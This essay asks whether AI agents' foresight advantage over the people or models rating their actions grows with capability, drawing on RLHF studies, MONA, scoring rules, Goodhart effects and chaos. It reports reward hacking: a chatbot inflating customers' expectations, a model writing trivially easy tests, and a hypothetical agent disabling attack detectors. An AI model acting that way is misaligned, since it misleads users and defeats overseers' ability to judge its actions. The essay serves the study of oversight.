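# Whether an AI's advantage in predicting consequences grows with its capability

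## The claim that stronger agents foresee what their raters cannot

An AI agent is a system that answers questions and also takes actions, such as editing files, running programs, sending messages and placing orders. Developers train agents partly by having a rater (called an "overseer" in some of the literature) score actions the agent proposes or has just taken. The rater can be a person or another model. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of action more frequent. Raters also judge actions after training, when someone has to approve or refuse an action before it goes ahead.

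Much of what makes an action good or bad lies in its effects, and the rater usually scores it before those effects occur, so the score includes a forecast. The worry is that if a more capable agent forecasts the effects of its actions better than its rater does, and the gap widens with each generation of agents, ratings will become less informed just as the actions they govern become more consequential.

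Suppose an agent that maintains a company's online shop proposes replacing the old in-house payment code with a ready-made library. The change passes every test, and checkout is faster the same afternoon. Six months later, the library's maintainers stop supporting the old database version the shop runs on, and the company's engineers spend three weeks on an unplanned migration. A rater who scores the proposal on the first day sees the faster checkout and the passing tests. The main drawback, the migration, is still only a possibility, and the agent and the rater may estimate its probability very differently.

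### Scoring before the effects arrive

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on human judgement, raters judge outputs before the consequences appear. They compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces this design to the first formulation of RLHF, which relied on quick comparisons that raters made without seeing how anyone later used the output. Such one-off judgements can be incomplete or misleading when consequences come late, according to the paper.

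*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how misleading immediate ratings can be, using a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could read a full table of product features that customers could not see, and each customer had a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution. The team trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given at the end of the conversation, with a larger language model playing the customer, then had 200 people test it against a second version. People rated the first version 3.74 out of 5 right after deciding whether to buy, but the average fell to 2.65 once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. The team also computed a "true utility", which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on price. The first version's customers averaged −0.16,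 so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Their immediate ratings had no significant correlation with their true utility.

The second chatbot had learned from ratings given after a simulated outcome. Its scores hardly changed once raters learned the truth (from 3.69 to 3.71), and its true utility was 0.43.

This is good evidence that early ratings can go badly wrong, and that training on them teaches a model to inflate the rater's expectations. It is weaker evidence about foresight, because the chatbot had the answer in a table that the customer could not open, so it did not have to predict anything difficult. The experimenters built this advantage into the setup, and a much weaker model with the same table would have had it too.

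### Christiano's argument about long horizons

In "Thoughts on reward engineering", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the underlying problem of training an agent to act well over the long run. Rewarding the agent for how things turn out would require observing many outcomes, and no training process can wait for effects that take decades; his example is a horizon of forty years. The only real approach he sees is to build the overseer's own expectations into the reward. The overseer must then predict what will happen and judge how good that would be.

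He allows that one can carry out the action and show the overseer its short-term effects before the overseer scores it, since any data available to the training process can also go to the overseer. In the shop, the rater could look at a week of checkout times first, but the database problem would still be more than five months off.

Christiano concedes that this arrangement limits the learner, in some sense, to the competence of whoever supplies the reward. With a human overseer, training would reward only human-level reasoning about long-term consequences, and he proposes to get past that limit with a separate step that amplifies the overseer's abilities. The limit applies to what training rewards, not to what the agent can predict. An agent that expects the migration earns no extra reward for avoiding it if the rater cannot foresee it.

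Near the end of the essay, Christiano offers a more precise standard. He suggests that a reward function may be good enough, even if it doesn't capture everything people want, when the agent cannot predict which of two outcomes with the same expected reward people would prefer. By this standard, the rater's ignorance about the database does no special harm so long as the agent is equally ignorant, but it becomes a problem when the agent can predict which of two equally rated proposals people would prefer and the rater cannot.

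At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method along these lines. An ordinary reinforcement learner picks actions for the sum of present and future rewards. Under MONA the agent at each step maximises only

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The estimate may draw on prediction markets or whole research projects, but it must not draw on what actually happened after the agent acted. The agent then has no incentive from training to learn plans whose point the overseer cannot see.

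In one MONA experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model trained the ordinary way wrote trivially easy tests and earned high reward, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the good tests.

Such a method gives up foresight the overseer lacks. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues argue that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous it was. AlphaGo did out-predict the people who would have rated it, but Go is a very favourable case for the claim. Its rules are fixed and fully known, and a program can play out as many continuations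 as its hardware allows, which nobody can do for six months of a software company's operations.

### Informed oversight

In the discussion under his essay, Christiano calls the rater's task informed oversight, which means being able to figure out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Seeing what the agent sees is not enough. In his example, an agent defends a computer network and earns reward whenever its overseer concludes that no attack took place. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing. An agent that understands those bits better could earn its reward by disabling the mechanisms that would have detected an attack.

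A reader in the same thread asks why the rater cannot give low scores to actions it does not understand. Christiano replies that some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a rater who rejects them all ends up with a much less useful agent. He adds that actions do not divide neatly into those we understand and those we don't, because any action has many consequences of both kinds. In the library example, the rater fully understands one consequence, the effect on checkout times.

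Christiano gives reasons to doubt that asking the agent to explain itself always works. The rater sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and some of what an agent knows comes from complicated regularities in its training data, which hints may not be enough to expose. He does not claim to have shown how often explanation fails. His main point is that nobody has a guarantee that the overseer can recover what the agent has learned.

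### The argument as premises

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Raters score actions before the main consequences arrive.
2. A more capable agent predicts those consequences better.
3. The rater's predictions do not improve at the same rate.
4. So the agent's advantage in prediction grows with its capability.

The premise about timing has the best support, though it does not hold in every case. A company can wait six months before scoring some actions, but this slows training. It can also simulate the outcome, as Liang and colleagues do, but a simulated outcome is still a forecast, made by the simulator instead of the rater. Their theoretical result is that the agent cannot influence this forecast if its sales talk is kept out of the simulator's input, even when the simulator is the agent's own model of the world. The result does not show that the simulator would have information about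 the database.

Greater capability seems almost by definition to bring better prediction, but everyone's foresight has limits. If some uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that it would remain even for the best possible forecaster with the same information, then agents improve more slowly as they approach that limit. The rater, though still behind, could then begin to catch up.

The premise about raters is the one I would expect a sceptic to press hardest, so it is worth asking what supports it.

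*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors by checking outputs alone, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. It also argues that oversight has become harder as capabilities have advanced. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems doing safety research, adds that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

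Neither argument includes measurements of anyone's forecasts. The mechanism in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* works even without a far-sighted agent. If training discards every proposal whose delayed downsides the rater notices, the surviving proposals will have downsides the rater misses, whether or not the agent foresaw them. Ratings can therefore get worse while the foresight gap stays the same.

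There are two objections to this same premise. The first is that checking a consequence may be easier than predicting it, though this is disputed. A rater who would never have thought of the database can look up the library's support schedule once the agent mentions it, and in that case a better agent makes the rater better informed. The second is that raters can use AI too. If they work with models of the same generation as the agent, their tools improve whenever the agent does.

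### Where an advantage could come from

An agent can out-predict its rater for several reasons, and they need not all grow with capability.

The most obvious reason an agent may foresee what its rater cannot is that it has more information. The agent may have read the shop's entire codebase and the library's public bug reports, while the rater has read a one-page summary. This advantage has little to do with the agent's intelligence, and the remedy is to give the rater the same material and time to read it. The shopping chatbot had this kind of advantage.

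Computation matters even when the agent and the rater have the same documents. The agent can trace each of several hundred dependencies and find the one that ties the library to a newer database, while a rater with twenty minutes will check only a few.

Facts absorbed in training are harder to share. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers a process that searches over programs, keeps one that predicts past data well, and applies it to new cases. That program can have accurate beliefs for which nobody has stated a reason. An agent trained on the histories of many software projects might expect this library to drop old databases because of something in the tone of its release notes. Christiano sees hope for an overseer who has the training data. If the program reasons by short deductions from a few axioms, the overseer can check that the axioms fit the data and then follow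 the deductions. A program that simulates a situation in fine physical detail is harder to check, because the overseer must also work out what that detail implies about, say, the people in the room.

Finally, the agent may know its own plan. For example, it may intend to build the next four features on top of the library, which would make the library hard to remove. Even a rater more capable than the agent can lack this knowledge. Similarly, someone who copies part of a finished Sudoku onto a blank grid knows that the fragment leads to a solution, while a stronger player who sees only the fragment may have to search for one.

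Only computation and absorbed facts look closely tied to capability. A large gap between today's agents and their raters would therefore not show that the gap grows with capability, because it might come mostly from documents the rater never received.

### Three gaps and a way to measure them

"Better informed" is hard to define. *Towards formalizing universality* considers requiring the better-informed party to be more accurate about every quantity, but rejects this as unachievable because even learning a true fact will almost certainly move some of a person's estimates in the wrong direction. The essay instead treats one party as better informed than another if a third party who knew both sets of beliefs would always side with that party. This definition suits a theoretical argument, but it depends on the choice of third party. For measurement, it is simpler to average accuracy over many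 predictions whose outcomes are known.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 that the library will force a migration within six months, and the rater gives 0.3. If the migration happens, the agent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the rater scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

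One outcome proves little, because a forecaster can give the right odds and still score badly through bad luck. Across 100 such proposals with the same two forecasts, 80 of which end in a migration, the agent's average score would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the rater's would be 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.41. The foresight gap is the difference between the two averages, 0.25.

The Brier score is also a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. An agent that believes 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 if it says 0.8 and a worse score of 0.20 if it exaggerates to 1.0. This matters because measuring the gap requires the agent's actual forecast, and an agent whose reward depends on approval may have reasons to state a different one.

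The size of the gap depends on what the rater has to work with, so we distinguish three quantities. In the table, the agent's average stays at 0.16, and the rater's probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | The rater's situation | Rater's probability | Rater's average Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided gap | Works alone | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Checked gap | Has seen a stated consequence ("this will force a migration") and tried to check it | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
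| Aided gap | Has AI help | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The definitions don't guarantee that the gap shrinks from one row to the next. Suppose the agent assures the rater that the library will support the old database for years, and the rater's check fails to expose the error. The rater's estimate drops to 0.1, the rater averages 0.65, and the checked gap is 0.49, nearly twice the unaided one. Whether either gap grows with capability is a separate question, because the unaided gap could widen from one generation of agents to the next while the checked gap stays flat, or the reverse.

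## How large the gap can get in theory

A little algebra shows how far an agent can pull ahead of a rater whose own forecasts never change. Take the payment library again, and suppose that everything anyone could know on the first day puts the chance of a forced migration at 30%. Write q for this best available probability and p for the probability a forecaster states. The forecaster's Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the migration happens and p² if it doesn't. Weighting the two by their chances gives an expected score of p² − 2pq + q, as Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, and this equals

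$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The term q(1 − q), here 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, is uncertainty the forecaster cannot reduce. The remainder, (p − q)², is avoidable error. It depends only on the distance between the forecast p and the true probability q, so misstating a probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score whether the event is likely or rare.

When the agent and the rater forecast the same event, the irreducible uncertainty cancels, and the foresight gap is the rater's avoidable error minus the agent's:

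$$\text{gap} = (p_{\text{rater}}-q)^2 - (p_{\text{agent}}-q)^2.$$

Suppose the best possible forecast from the available information is 0.30, the rater predicts 0.10, and the agent predicts 0.25. The rater's avoidable error is 0.04 and the agent's is 0.0025, so the gap is 0.0375. A perfect agent would predict 0.30 and bring the gap to 0.04, and no later agent could widen it further with the same information.

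The gap between an agent and this fixed rater rises with capability and then levels off. If successive agents start at the rater's 0.10 and move towards 0.30 in steps of five percentage points, the first step adds 0.0175 to the gap, and the next three add 0.0125, 0.0075 and 0.0025. In the earlier example, where 80 of 100 proposals ended in a migration, the agent's forecast of 0.8 was already perfect, so no later agent with the same information could have widened any of the three gaps.

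Nobody can observe q, so researchers have to estimate the gap from outcomes, and both forecasters must predict the same events. Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across datasets whose events are not equally predictable. An agent that moves to less predictable projects can get a worse score even though its forecasting has improved.

Luck can also hide differences of this size. In Hoessly's simulations, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect forecaster had a median score of 0.167 over 300 outcomes. A forecaster with random errors of up to 0.2 in either direction had a median of 0.179. In 95% of the runs the perfect forecaster's score fell between 0.144 and 0.190, a range much wider than the difference between the two medians.

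### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling of 0.04 holds only while the forecaster's information stays the same. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) show that when a forecaster learns more, irreducible uncertainty falls by exactly the variance of the better-informed probabilities around the old one.

Suppose the agent can write to the library's maintainers and ask about their plans. A quarter of the time, the reply raises the chance of a migration to 0.9, and otherwise it lowers the chance to 0.1. The average is still 0.30, but irreducible uncertainty has dropped from 0.21 to 0.09. A rater who never sees the replies and says 0.10 every time still averages 0.25, so the largest possible gap is now 0.16, four times what it was. Even a rater who said 0.30 every time, the best possible answer without the replies,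 could score 0.12 worse than the agent.

An agent's advantage can come from computation or information. Extra computation moves the agent's p towards a fixed q, with diminishing returns. Extra information, such as documents the rater hasn't seen, facts absorbed in training or knowledge of the agent's own plan, changes q itself. The gap can therefore keep growing against a fixed rater only if agents keep acquiring information that the rater doesn't get.

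The gap is largest when the agent knows every outcome in advance, because its Brier score is then 0 and the gap equals the rater's whole score. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 0.5 to every question, so the gap cannot exceed 0.25 against a rater who does at least that well. It can be larger only against raters who would do better to ignore what they had heard and answer 0.5, such as the misled rater in the earlier example, who averaged 0.65.

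The ceiling on the agent's lead falls quickly as the rater improves, because the errors are squared. If the rater with the original information moves its estimate from 0.10 to 0.20, the ceiling falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the agent at 0.25 leads by only 0.0075.

The gap can therefore shrink even when the rater improves more slowly than the agent. If the next agent cuts its error by 80%, from 0.05 to 0.01, and the rater cuts its error by only 25%, from 0.20 to 0.15, the gap shrinks from 0.0375 to 0.0224, because the agent had almost no error left to remove. The gap grows only if raters hardly improve at all or agents keep finding information the raters lack.

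### Picking the top-rated action

A gap of 0.04 on the Brier scale can matter despite being small, because it is an average over all the actions a rater might see. An agent chooses an action that rates well, and the gap for that action may be larger than the average.

Errors in probabilities lead to errors in ratings of value. A rater who puts the probability of the migration at 0.10 instead of 0.30 overlooks, in expectation, 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 weeks of engineering work, and rates the library too highly by that amount. The same rater will rate other proposals too low. Suppose the errors average zero over all proposals and have a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 0.5, while the true values have an SD of 1. Suppose also that both are normally distributed and that the errors are independent of the true values. Real differences in value then account for 80% of the variance in the ratings,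 which makes this a good rater by most standards.

Now the agent generates K candidate actions and takes the one with the highest rating. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how far that action's rating will exceed its true value on average:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here h² is the share of the ratings' variance that reflects true value (0.8), σ is the SD of the ratings (√1.25, or about 1.12), and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates, κ is about 2.51 and the rater overrates the winner by about 0.56. For 10,000 candidates, κ is about 3.85 and the rater overrates the winner by about 0.86. The rater is equally accurate in both cases, but with more candidates, the winner is more likely to be one that the rater greatly overrated.

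The overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. Multiplying the candidates by a hundred raised it by only about half, and according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), κ cannot exceed √(2 log K), where log is the natural logarithm. The winner's true value also rises, from about 2.24 with 100 candidates to about 3.44 with 10,000, so an agent that considers more candidates still chooses better actions, though not as good as their ratings suggest.

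*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in the context of business decisions. If someone makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. The forum essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option is truly worth 0 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty.

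The gap shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the option chosen then tends to be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their published figures for how fast it shrinks. With true values one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

The same thing happens in the model above. If a better agent's proposals are all about equally good, so that their true values have an SD of 0.5 instead of 1, the best of 100 is overrated by 0.89 instead of 0.56, again with no change in the rater.

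How much harm this does depends on what the ratings are used for. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly distinguishes overestimating the winner from regret, the loss from picking the wrong option. In the model, the regret is smaller than the overestimate. A perfect rater's choice would be worth about 0.26 more than the option actually picked from 100, and about 0.41 more than the one picked from 10,000.

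The overestimate causes harm when someone has to decide whether to act at all. Hu and Tang consider a single mildly harmful proposal, with a true value of −e, and an unbiased rater whose error has a standard deviation of e. The rater rejects the proposal about five times in six. When the rater approves it, they have overestimated its value by about 1.53e on average, so a harmful action goes ahead with a positive score.

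Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with a prior, an estimate of how good such options usually are. In the model, this means multiplying every rating by 0.8, which makes the winner's score right on average. Readers of the forum essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. One of them also pointed out that the correction usually won't change which option is chosen. It doesn't in the model, because multiplying all the ratings by the same number keeps them in the same order. The order changes only if the rater knows which ratings are less reliable than others, and the rater may not know that for an unfamiliar kind of action.

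Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final version's score on them exceeded its accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The test sets rated the instructions without forecasting anything, but the example shows how much a noisy score can overstate the quality of the option it is used to select.

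None of this requires foresight from the agent. If a random generator produced the 10,000 candidates, the rater would overrate the winner by the same 0.86.

Testing a rater on ordinary actions may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, but the option it ranks highest produces no benefit. The model's few bad estimates are where data are sparse, and choosing the option with the highest estimate picks out one of these errors. A rater with an excellent average score on familiar proposals could fail in the same way on an unusual proposal that it rates highest.

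### Errors with heavy tails

The model's reassuring result, that true value rises along with the ratings, depends on how the errors are distributed. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution and much more common in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial returns.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result of selecting actions by an imperfect rating can depend on the tails of the rating's error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One part of the paper treats the rating as true value plus an independent error and considers only actions rated above a threshold, which is raised without limit. If the error has light enough tails and true value has no upper bound, the expected true value of the remaining actions also rises without limit. If the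 error has heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of true value, it falls back to the average for all actions.

If rating errors are normally distributed, an action rated 10 most likely combines high true value with an error in its favor. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error alone can account for the whole 10, so a very high rating is most probably a large mistake about an ordinary action. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports, however, that selecting on ratings remains useful if true value has the heavier tail.

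Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly good news about those models, but weaker evidence about people or models that forecast the effects of actions. A rater who overlooks a small chance of losing every customer record makes a far larger error than usual, and a few such errors are enough to make a tail heavy.

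Independence is the less realistic assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. In their counterexample, the errors are light-tailed and the rater is unbiased at every level of true value. The rater judges very good and very bad actions perfectly and errs only on middling ones. Past a certain point, nearly all the highest ratings go to middling actions that the rater has overrated, so the expected true value of the top-rated actions falls back to average.

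Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that value and error are independent and worked through two cases. In the first, both are normally distributed but correlated, and value varies more than error. True value then keeps rising with the rating, at a rate that depends on the correlation. With the SDs used above and no correlation, each extra point of rating adds about 0.8 points of true value at extreme ratings. This falls to about 0.71 if the rater tends to overrate the better actions (a correlation of 0.5), and rises to 1 if the rater tends to underrate them to the same degree (a correlation of -0.5).

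In their second case, the error has heavy tails and tends to be largest where true value is lowest. Selecting for high ratings then drives true value to its minimum, which is worse than picking at random. They built the example to show what is possible, so it isn't evidence of how often real raters behave this way. But one would expect this pattern if the most harmful actions were also the hardest to recognize as harmful.

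### What "grows" can mean

So far, "the gap grows" has meant that the agent's lead in average accuracy increases on a fixed set of questions. That lead has a ceiling, which only new information for the agent can raise if the rater stays the same. But people who worry about the gap often mean something else by it, and whether the gap grows can depend on which meaning is used.

The gap could grow in how far ahead agents can predict. Suppose raters can predict events better than the base rate (how often such events happen in general) does up to one month ahead, while agents can do so up to three months ahead and their successors up to six. The agents' lead would then have grown from two months to five, and this could happen even if their advantage on questions about the next month had stopped growing long before.

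The advantage can also grow with the number of effects foreseen. A Brier score measures accuracy only on questions someone has thought to ask, such as whether the library will force a migration. If one agent foresees five effects that the rater never considered and the next agent foresees fifty, the second agent's advantage over the rater across the whole action may be ten times as large, even though the gap on each effect stays below 0.04.

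The Brier score also doesn't measure how much harm the effects a rater misses would cause. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of destroying a company's customer records and the rater puts the chance at zero. The avoidable error is 0.0004, a hundredth of the error on the library, though the loss could put the company out of business. Now suppose the rater improves and estimates the same 2% risk at 1%, while the next agent works for a company with ten times as many records. The rater's avoidable error falls to a quarter of what it was, but the expected loss it overlooks grows fivefold.

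## Chaos, noise and the limits on everyone's foresight

An agent's lead can grow if each generation of agents sees further ahead than the last, but in some systems seeing further takes far more resources. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so any forecaster, however capable, who starts from a slightly wrong measurement soon has a badly wrong prediction. A sceptic about the foresight gap can therefore argue that, beyond some horizon, the agent is guessing too.

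### The horizon formula

Call the initial error δ and suppose it grows at a rate λ, so that after time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the horizon:

$$T=\frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

Measuring the starting state more precisely extends a forecast very little, because the forecast's range grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If errors double every day, a forecaster who measures the starting state a thousand times more precisely can predict about ten days further ahead. Ten more days require another thousandfold improvement. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) also states in a note that reducing the initial uncertainty extends predictions only logarithmically.

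If the agent and the rater tolerate the same error, Δ cancels when we subtract one horizon from the other:

$$T_{\text{agent}}-T_{\text{rater}}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta_{\text{rater}}}{\delta_{\text{agent}}}.$$

This lead can keep growing under the formula. If each generation of agents halves its initial error while the rater's stays the same, the lead grows by one doubling time per generation, which is one day in the example. Agents therefore have to shrink their error exponentially to extend their horizon steadily, and the horizon stops growing when they reach the smallest error that physics or the instrument budget allows.

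Better reasoning doesn't automatically reduce δ, either. An agent that thinks faster than its rater but reads the same thermometer starts with the same measurement error. It can gain by inferring more from the readings or by designing a better thermometer, but much of any advantage in a chaotic system comes from information that the agent could share with the rater.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

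Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analyzes a simplified game of pinball with three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two of them is at least 5 cm. The ball moves in straight lines at constant speed and bounces off the disks without losing energy. The player wants to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible.

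Take two launches on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is round, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. The angle between those directions is at least the distance between the paths divided by R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the difference in direction doubles, and the two paths spread apart as they cross the gap to the next disk. When they get there, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

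$$\frac{2L}{R}=\frac{2\times 5}{2}=5.$$

Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least 5. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m across. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty of that size has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the disk in the center while the other missed it.

Better aim can't get around this. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom would make its velocity less certain, and the prediction would fail after a similar number of bounces. More thinking doesn't help either, because the ball's path follows from simple geometry.

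If the agent measures with atomic precision and the rater measures to a tenth of a millimeter, a million times more coarsely, the rater can predict ln(10⁶)/ln 5 ≈ 8.6 fewer bounces than the agent, or only about three. The table shows how both do on a yes-or-no question about the ball's next move, for which an uninformed forecaster would say 50%.

| Bounces | Agent's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Foresight gap (Brier) |
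|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 nanometers | 2.5 mm | about 0 |
| 8 | 0.04 mm | larger than the board | about 0.25 |
| 13 | 12 cm | larger than the board | 0 |

The gap in accuracy begins when the rater's forecast fails and ends when the agent's does. Between those points, it is already as large as it can be against a rater who knows to say 50%. More intelligence can't extend the agent's lead of 8.6 bounces, because this agent is already at the physical limit. The rater can cut the lead by 1.4 bounces with a camera ten times as precise, and could eliminate it by using the agent's measurements.

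Pinball is an unusually clean case. The formula needs a value for λ to give a horizon, and λ varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the characteristic time for errors to grow at less than a second for chaos in networks of neurons. For the slow churning of the Earth's mantle, which drives earthquakes and volcanoes, it is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos in the mantle puts no practical limit on anyone's predictions. Earthquakes are still hard to predict, partly for lack of data, because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault.

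Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that most systems people care about are messier than the textbook examples, and that it is harder to prove anything about their inherent unpredictability. The payment library from the earlier example is one. Whether its maintainers drop support for the old database depends on activity in several human brains, parts of which may well be chaotic. But maintainers also publish schedules and mostly keep to them. Nobody has measured a λ for such decisions, so we can't use chaos theory to determine whether six months is within the horizon.

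### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior long-term strategy would give an AI system less of an advantage in taking control from humanity than people fear. Their first technical claim is that returns to information-processing skill diminish as the time horizon gets longer. This claim is broader than one about chaos, since it doesn't depend on a system being chaotic in the strict sense.

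They argue that in any sufficiently complex situation, predicting the consequences of a particular action, as a rater must, becomes inherently more uncertain as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster's error rises until it levels off at the error of some simple rule of thumb, such as predicting the historical average. A sophisticated model beats the rule by a wide margin over short horizons but loses its advantage over long ones. They cite weather forecasts, whose accuracy falls sharply with time, and suggest that macroeconomic forecasts behave similarly.

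Skill also adds little at very short horizons, because simple rules already get close to the right answer. Barak and Edelman use the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term "Goldilocks zone" for the range between very short and very long horizons, where effort helps most. In the shop example, either party can predict that tomorrow's checkout will be about as fast as today's, and neither knows much about the company in twenty years. The forced migration six months out may be in the middle range. If so, it is the kind of consequence for which a more capable agent would have the largest lead.

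On this account, the foresight gap rises and then falls, as in the pinball table, but there is no formula for where it peaks. Barak and Edelman describe their graph of it as a cartoon. As agents improve, they can presumably beat the rater at longer horizons, so even on this account the gap at six months could grow for years before it levels off.

As evidence, they cite Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance examinations, compiled by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

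| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Parliamentarians | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman count the CEOs and politicians as making long-horizon decisions, and these groups score lower than the doctors, lawyers and economists. They argue that if leading a company or a country depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. They concede that companies might do better with cleverer CEOs, but they doubt that companies would keep hiring the wrong people when the CEOs of the largest companies earn about three times as much as doctors.

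The data only weakly support a claim about foresight, because they show who gets which job, and nobody scored these men's predictions. Medical schools select students by their grades, while voters and boards also look for other things. The heads of large companies also score about as high as the lawyers, and CEOs' scores rise with company size, even though large companies probably plan at least as far ahead as small ones. Even a perfect correlation among people would be weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

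The sorting of jobs by time horizon is also debatable. One reader of the essay pointed out that scientific programs can run for decades, that a good software engineer plans an architecture long before its benefits appear, and that many companies care mainly about the next quarter.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos*, from AI Impacts, accepts part of Barak and Edelman's argument but objects to how they put it. It says that performing as well as possible in a chaotic system may still take a lot of skill, because it is difficult to find the right rules of thumb and know when to use them. The marginal benefit of more intelligence falls, but not to zero. A trade-off between intelligence and some other quality that CEOs need, such as charisma, would then explain the Swedish scores just as well. The report also says the horizon should depend on how chaotic or complex the system is, since a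 year is a long time for the weather but a very short time for the Earth's mantle.

The objection matters for long-range predictions. Suppose the agent and the rater must estimate the probability that the shop will still exist in ten years, and neither can foresee anything specific about it. If 30% of comparable shops last that long, an agent that knows this says 0.3. A rater who treats it as a coin flip says 0.5 and has an avoidable error of (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. The agent still predicts better, but its whole advantage is one statistic, which it could tell the rater and the rater could look up.

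### Acting well without seeing far

Arguments from chaos can easily go too far and imply that even people can't plan. People build bridges and run airlines despite turbulent air by exploiting the regularities they have found. To show that chaos will keep agents close to the human level, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are, and chaos theory doesn't address that question.

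Professional pinball players cope with chaos by catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming it carefully at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Heninger notes that they score mostly in the parts of the board where the ball's motion is predictable, and stay away from the disks. An agent that picks its own plans can likewise prefer plans whose steps it can predict. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay made the related objection that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so showing that such strategies usually fail isn't enough.

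This weakens the argument that chaos limits the gap. Even if chaos limits the gap on the average question, the rater can still face a large one if the agent chooses actions from the middle range, where its advantage is largest. The agent need not choose those actions, though, and plans that avoid chaos may also be easier for the rater to predict.

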